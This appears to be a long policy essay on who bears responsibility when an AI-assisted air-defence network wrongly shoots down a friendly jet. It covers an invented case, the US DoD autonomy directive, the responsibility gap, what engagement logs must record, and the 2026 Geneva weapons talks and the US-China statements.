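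| Command-post crew | The label and its score | Whether the neural network was switched on | Run it and pass on its labels |
| Launcher crew | That they had a valid order | Whether the launcher was ready | Fire when ordered |
| Approving officer | The track, the label and the score | Whether to approve the shot | Engage hostile missiles |
| Sector commander | The neural network's average accuracy | The rules for firing, and crew training | Set those rules |

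The assignment software is not in the table because nobody can discipline a program or put it on trial. The officer made the decision without knowing about the radar's fault or the gap in the training data, and the people who knew about either problem did not know that a shot would depend on it.

Small changes to the facts would change who is to blame. If the officer's screen showed a warning about the IFF fault, approving the shot was careless. If the radar crew had a duty to warn other units and an easy way to do it, they failed in that duty. If the network had no message for reporting a faulty IFF receiver, the people who approved its design are more to blame than the crew. If the supplier warned the programme office about the training data but the office left the warning out of the operators' manual, the office is mainly responsible.

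### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires appropriate levels of human judgement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can exercise that judgement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive also leaves unclear who decides what is appropriate. A fixed standard would probably work badly for both a missile attack on a ship and a slow search for tanks, but the flexible standard does not determine whether 20 seconds and a label were enough for the officer.

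Some of the directive's narrower duties fit the invented case better. Operators must get "transparent feedback on system status", and a display that hid the IFF fault arguably did not provide it. The military services must certify that operators have trained on a system's capabilities and limits. Commanders must use a system in ways consistent with its testing, so the sector commander should have asked whether anyone had tested the neural network with a faulty IFF receiver.

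Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

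The network in the invented case would need neither review. It counts as semi-autonomous because the officer approves each target, and the directive allows software in such a system to find, identify and prioritise targets. If the Army removed the approval step, so that the officer could only stop a shot, the network would become an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It would still be exempt from both reviews if the Army used it to defend a base or a crewed ship against missiles that left very little time to react. The programme would only have to document why it was exempt and go through ordinary testing and legal review.

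The Department of Defense's 2012 policy exempted defences for crewed bases and on board crewed platforms from senior review. The 2023 version extended the exemption to networked defence, including weapons located away from the base they protect. The lack of time in a missile attack is a good reason to exempt defensive weapons, but the case is weaker for a network, because one wrong label can reach many launchers. Senior officials need not review a new classifier that labels aircraft for every battery in a region, although they would review a new autonomous weapon for attacking tanks.

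The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The review's practical effect is hard to judge. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In January 2023 an official declined to say whether that had changed.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the weapon. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover the coastal radar or the command post, neither of which carries a missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted this view, a programme would have to test and review a new classifier together with the launchers that use its labels, rather than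 treat it as a minor change to a radar display.

### When the link fails

If the communications link to an uncrewed platform degraded or failed, the 2012 directive explicitly prohibited the platform's semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The 2023 version has no equivalent rule under that name. The closest provision requires a system to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A lost link does not necessarily trigger it. A missile that hits the wrong aircraft 30 seconds after launch, inside the permitted area, has stayed within the time and area limits even if nobody could have called it off.

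The definitions in the directive's glossary restrict what a system may do after losing its link:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, with or without a link. For these weapons, much of the 2012 rule therefore survives.
- An operator-supervised weapon must let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the system fails, for example through degraded communications. A launcher that kept firing after losing contact with its only operator would therefore not seem to fit the definition, and might lose its exemption from senior review.

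This reading is reasonable, but a designer has to piece it together from separate definitions. The 2012 rule was explicit about what the weapon must not do. Air-defence programmes could restore that clarity by stating in their own requirements what each launcher does when its link fails and who takes over engagement authority.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since the 2023 text.

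The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, such as free speech and privacy, but its accountability clause does not cover wrong engagements. A more useful clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, an official should have approved every material change a supplier makes to a classifier, and investigators can ask that official what tests were done beforehand.

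### Commanders, states and suppliers

Command responsibility, a doctrine of international criminal law, makes commanders liable for war crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit the invented case well, because a mistaken shot at one's own aircraft is ordinarily not a war crime and a neural network cannot be the subordinate who commits one. It would still fit poorly if the aircraft had been a civil airliner, because the officer honestly believed it was a missile and most war crimes require intent or something close to it.

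Military discipline covers more, because a commander can be at fault for carelessness even if no subordinate committed a crime. The sector commander would have a weak defence if testers had reported that the neural network often mislabelled aircraft whose IFF replies were missing, and the commander had left it on in a sector with IFF faults. But penalties have been uncertain even in the older cases, such as the reprimand recommended after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown and the replacement of USS Gettysburg's captain.

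Just Security gives an example in which even the commander's decision is hard to identify. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and the drones then search for them individually. If the drones attack something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation is responsible. A fire-control network could create a similar problem if two tracks swap identities after an officer has approved a shot at one of them.

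A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, including mistakes that break international law, even if no individual was careless. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. In 1992 a US appeals court ruled in *Koohi v. United States* that the victims' families could not sue the government or the manufacturers of the ship's weapon systems over a wartime combat decision. The US did not accept legal liability, but in 1996 it agreed to pay the families $61.8 million as part of a settlement with Iran.

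State responsibility offers much less when a state shoots down its own aircraft, since no other state has been wronged. US courts generally bar service members from suing their government over injuries that arise from their service. In the invented case, the jet crew's families would receive military death benefits but would probably have no court in which to find out why the network failed.

Responsibility is harder to assign in a coalition network. If one country's launcher fired on a bad track from another country's radar, the country that fired would answer for the shot. The country that supplied the track would have a good defence if it did not know the track was wrong or that anyone would fire on it. Allies could settle this in advance by agreeing who must report sensor faults, how quickly, and who pays if they don't.

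Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to determine, before using a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The US is not a party, but the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews when the services acquire or modify autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A programme that retrains a classifier therefore has to decide whether it has modified the weapon.

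These reviews are getting faster, at least for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, Defense Secretary Hegseth's September 2026 memo calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the required information. That may be enough time for a gun that lawyers already know, but for a learned classifier the outcome depends mostly on what the "required information" includes. If lawyers can require error rates for civil aircraft and for faulty sensors, the ten days start only after someone has measured them. More time would hardly help lawyers who receive only an average accuracy, because it doesn't show those error rates.

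A legal review cannot replace a safety review. It assesses whether forces can use a weapon lawfully, so a network that occasionally shoots down friendly aircraft could pass.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that their makers cannot fully predict their behavior and their operators cannot fully control it, so it would be unfair to blame either for some of the harm. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. A network also divides knowledge and control among people who may never speak to one another, which would make responsibility hard to assign even if every component were predictable. In the invented case, each person could give an honest and fairly convincing reason why someone else was better placed to prevent the shot.

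The usual answer is that people remain responsible because they choose to use the weapon. War on the Rocks argues that talk of humans in or on the loop wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. On this view, people are accountable for the decision to authorise force, which they make before deploying the weapon. An artillery officer cannot call back a shell after firing it, but is still held responsible for where it was aimed.

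The artillery comparison works well for a single weapon with known behaviour but less well for the network, because nobody authorised the whole chain. One person approved the radar, another the classifier and another the launcher, and the combination may have formed only that evening, when one battery lost its radar and switched to a neighbour's. For the comparison to hold, a commander would have to approve the connections as well as the parts, for instance by listing which radars a classifier may use and what happens when one reports a fault.

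The reply also relies on people doing careful work before deployment, and the evidence on that is mixed. Most of the ten Pentagon AI projects in the GAO's October 2026 audit had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, which come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. KJZZ reports that the division that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February.

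The two sides would often agree on what to do. If the radar crew ignored a duty to report the IFF fault, both would hold the crew responsible. They differ most when nobody was careless. Suppose the IFF equipment worked, but the jet was too badly damaged to reply. The classifier had passed 30,000 representative trials and the officer followed the rules, but the label was wrong for a reason no tester had foreseen. Those who reject the gap would have the state pay compensation and fix the software, as it would after an undetected crack made a rocket motor explode. Those who accept it would object that a cracked motor does not choose whom to attack, and that the victims are owed a person who answers for that choice.

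The disagreement also affects design. People who think the gap is real and serious will want to forbid arrangements in which no person can understand and control an engagement. Human Rights Watch, for example, wants to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Those who think commanders and states are answerable anyway will prefer to keep these weapons legal and improve testing and training.

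For air-defence networks, the reply seems right about who is formally answerable, but it gives too little weight to what that person could have known. Naming a commander as accountable will not prevent a wrong shot if no fault report can reach that commander, and it may make matters worse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Here that person would be the approving officer. If the Army punished the officer but left the network unchanged, the next officer would have to rely on the same screen.

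An approval step therefore does not settle who is responsible. It would be more useful to name, before deployment, the person responsible for each duty in the table: reporting sensor faults, approving a new version of the classifier, deciding which radars may send it data, and switching it off. This would close most of the responsibility gap in the invented case, but it would not settle who answers when nobody was careless.

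### What a log must hold

None of this helps if investigators cannot find out what happened. The US Army had this kind of problem with Next Generation Command and Control, a new system meant to bring the data and applications commanders use into one shared network. Anduril leads the team building a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division.

In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal memo dated 5 September in which the Army's chief technology officer rated the early prototype a very high security risk. The memo said the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance, and there was no logging to track misuse.

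The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Both responses are plausible, since a prototype is supposed to reveal such problems early, and the memo did not report that anyone had misused the system. The Army kept expanding the programme. It planned for the whole 4th Infantry Division to use the system in 2026 and for the 25th Infantry Division to use a second version, led by Lockheed Martin.

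The memo was about security, but the same defects would weaken an investigation into a wrong shot. If ten people can change a track's label and the system does not record who did, investigators cannot tell a software error from a mistaken click. Closing the vulnerabilities does not prove the records are good enough. The Army could test that by giving investigators only the logs from an exercise and asking them to reconstruct one fire mission.

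The Pentagon's directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not list what an engagement log must contain. To reconstruct the invented case, investigators would need:

- Inputs: every radar measurement and IFF reply, including late and missing ones, with the time and the unit it came from.
- Condition: which sensors, links and functions each unit believed were working.
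- Versions: the exact classifier, settings and firing rules in use on each unit.
- Outputs: the label, its score, the weapons the software considered and the one it recommended.
- Display: what the officer's screen showed, and for how long.
- Orders: who was logged in, what authority they held, what they approved, and what people said by voice.
- Effects: which commands reached the launcher and the missile, and what both then did.

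The record of what the officer's screen showed is easy to overlook. The network's logs would list a warning as delivered if it reached headquarters, even if it was hidden behind two menus for the whole 20 seconds. Without the screen record, investigators might conclude that the officer had ignored the warning.

Investigators also need the units' clocks to agree. If two clocks differ by two seconds, a jet flying at 250 metres per second will appear in the units' logs at positions 500 metres apart. With another aircraft nearby, investigators could match the officer's order to the wrong one. They would also struggle to establish whether a warning came just before or just after the approval.

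With a complete log, engineers can rerun the same version of the classifier on the same inputs and should get the same label and score. If they don't, either the log is incomplete or the software has a random element that they need to understand. They can then restore the lost IFF replies and run the classifier again. If the label changes to "friendly", the radar fault was a cause of the error, and investigators should look at who knew about the fault. If the classifier still labels the jet as a missile, repairing the radar would not have corrected the label, and the training and testing deserve more attention.

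Storage is not a serious obstacle for most of this. If a network follows 1,000 tracks and saves one kilobyte per track every second, a day's record takes

1,000 × 1 kB × 86,400 = 86.4 gigabytes,

which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Raw radar echoes take far more space, so units might keep them only for the minutes around each engagement. Losing the record is a bigger danger, since recorders can fail, as the Patriot battalion's reportedly had in 2003. If each recorder fails one time in ten, independently of the others, keeping copies at three units reduces the chance of losing all of them to one in 1,000.

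The Pentagon has begun to require part of such a record. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Developers also remain fully accountable for code that AI writes for them. These rules would help investigators trace the origin of a fire-control program, but they do not cover what the program did during an engagement.

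### Geneva and Shenzhen, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations were still sharply divided at an expert session in March. Several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

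The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal form. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although the experts may recommend one. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported treaty negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

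The main obstacle was the convention's consensus rule, which lets any one state block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the US, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The talks therefore produced a written commitment to keep working until 2028, which does not oblige any state to change a weapon, keep a log or leave a person in control.

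The US and China made their statements in the same week, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the strongest version when he described the talks in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

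China's published account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage does not mention weapons or military decisions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

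Bessent's own wording also varied. In the same interview, he limited the commitment to "major military actions" and then to launching a "major military operation". A single defensive shot at a supposed missile is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so only the broad version would cover the invented engagement. The engagement would satisfy even that version, because an officer approved the launch.

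An unwritten understanding between the two leaders may still be useful, for example by making their armed forces more cautious about automating an attack. But neither government can check the other's compliance with a sentence whose scope is unclear, and neither has described how it would try. The US Congress could write more precise duties into law. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 on human accountability and on protecting human skills as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed either.
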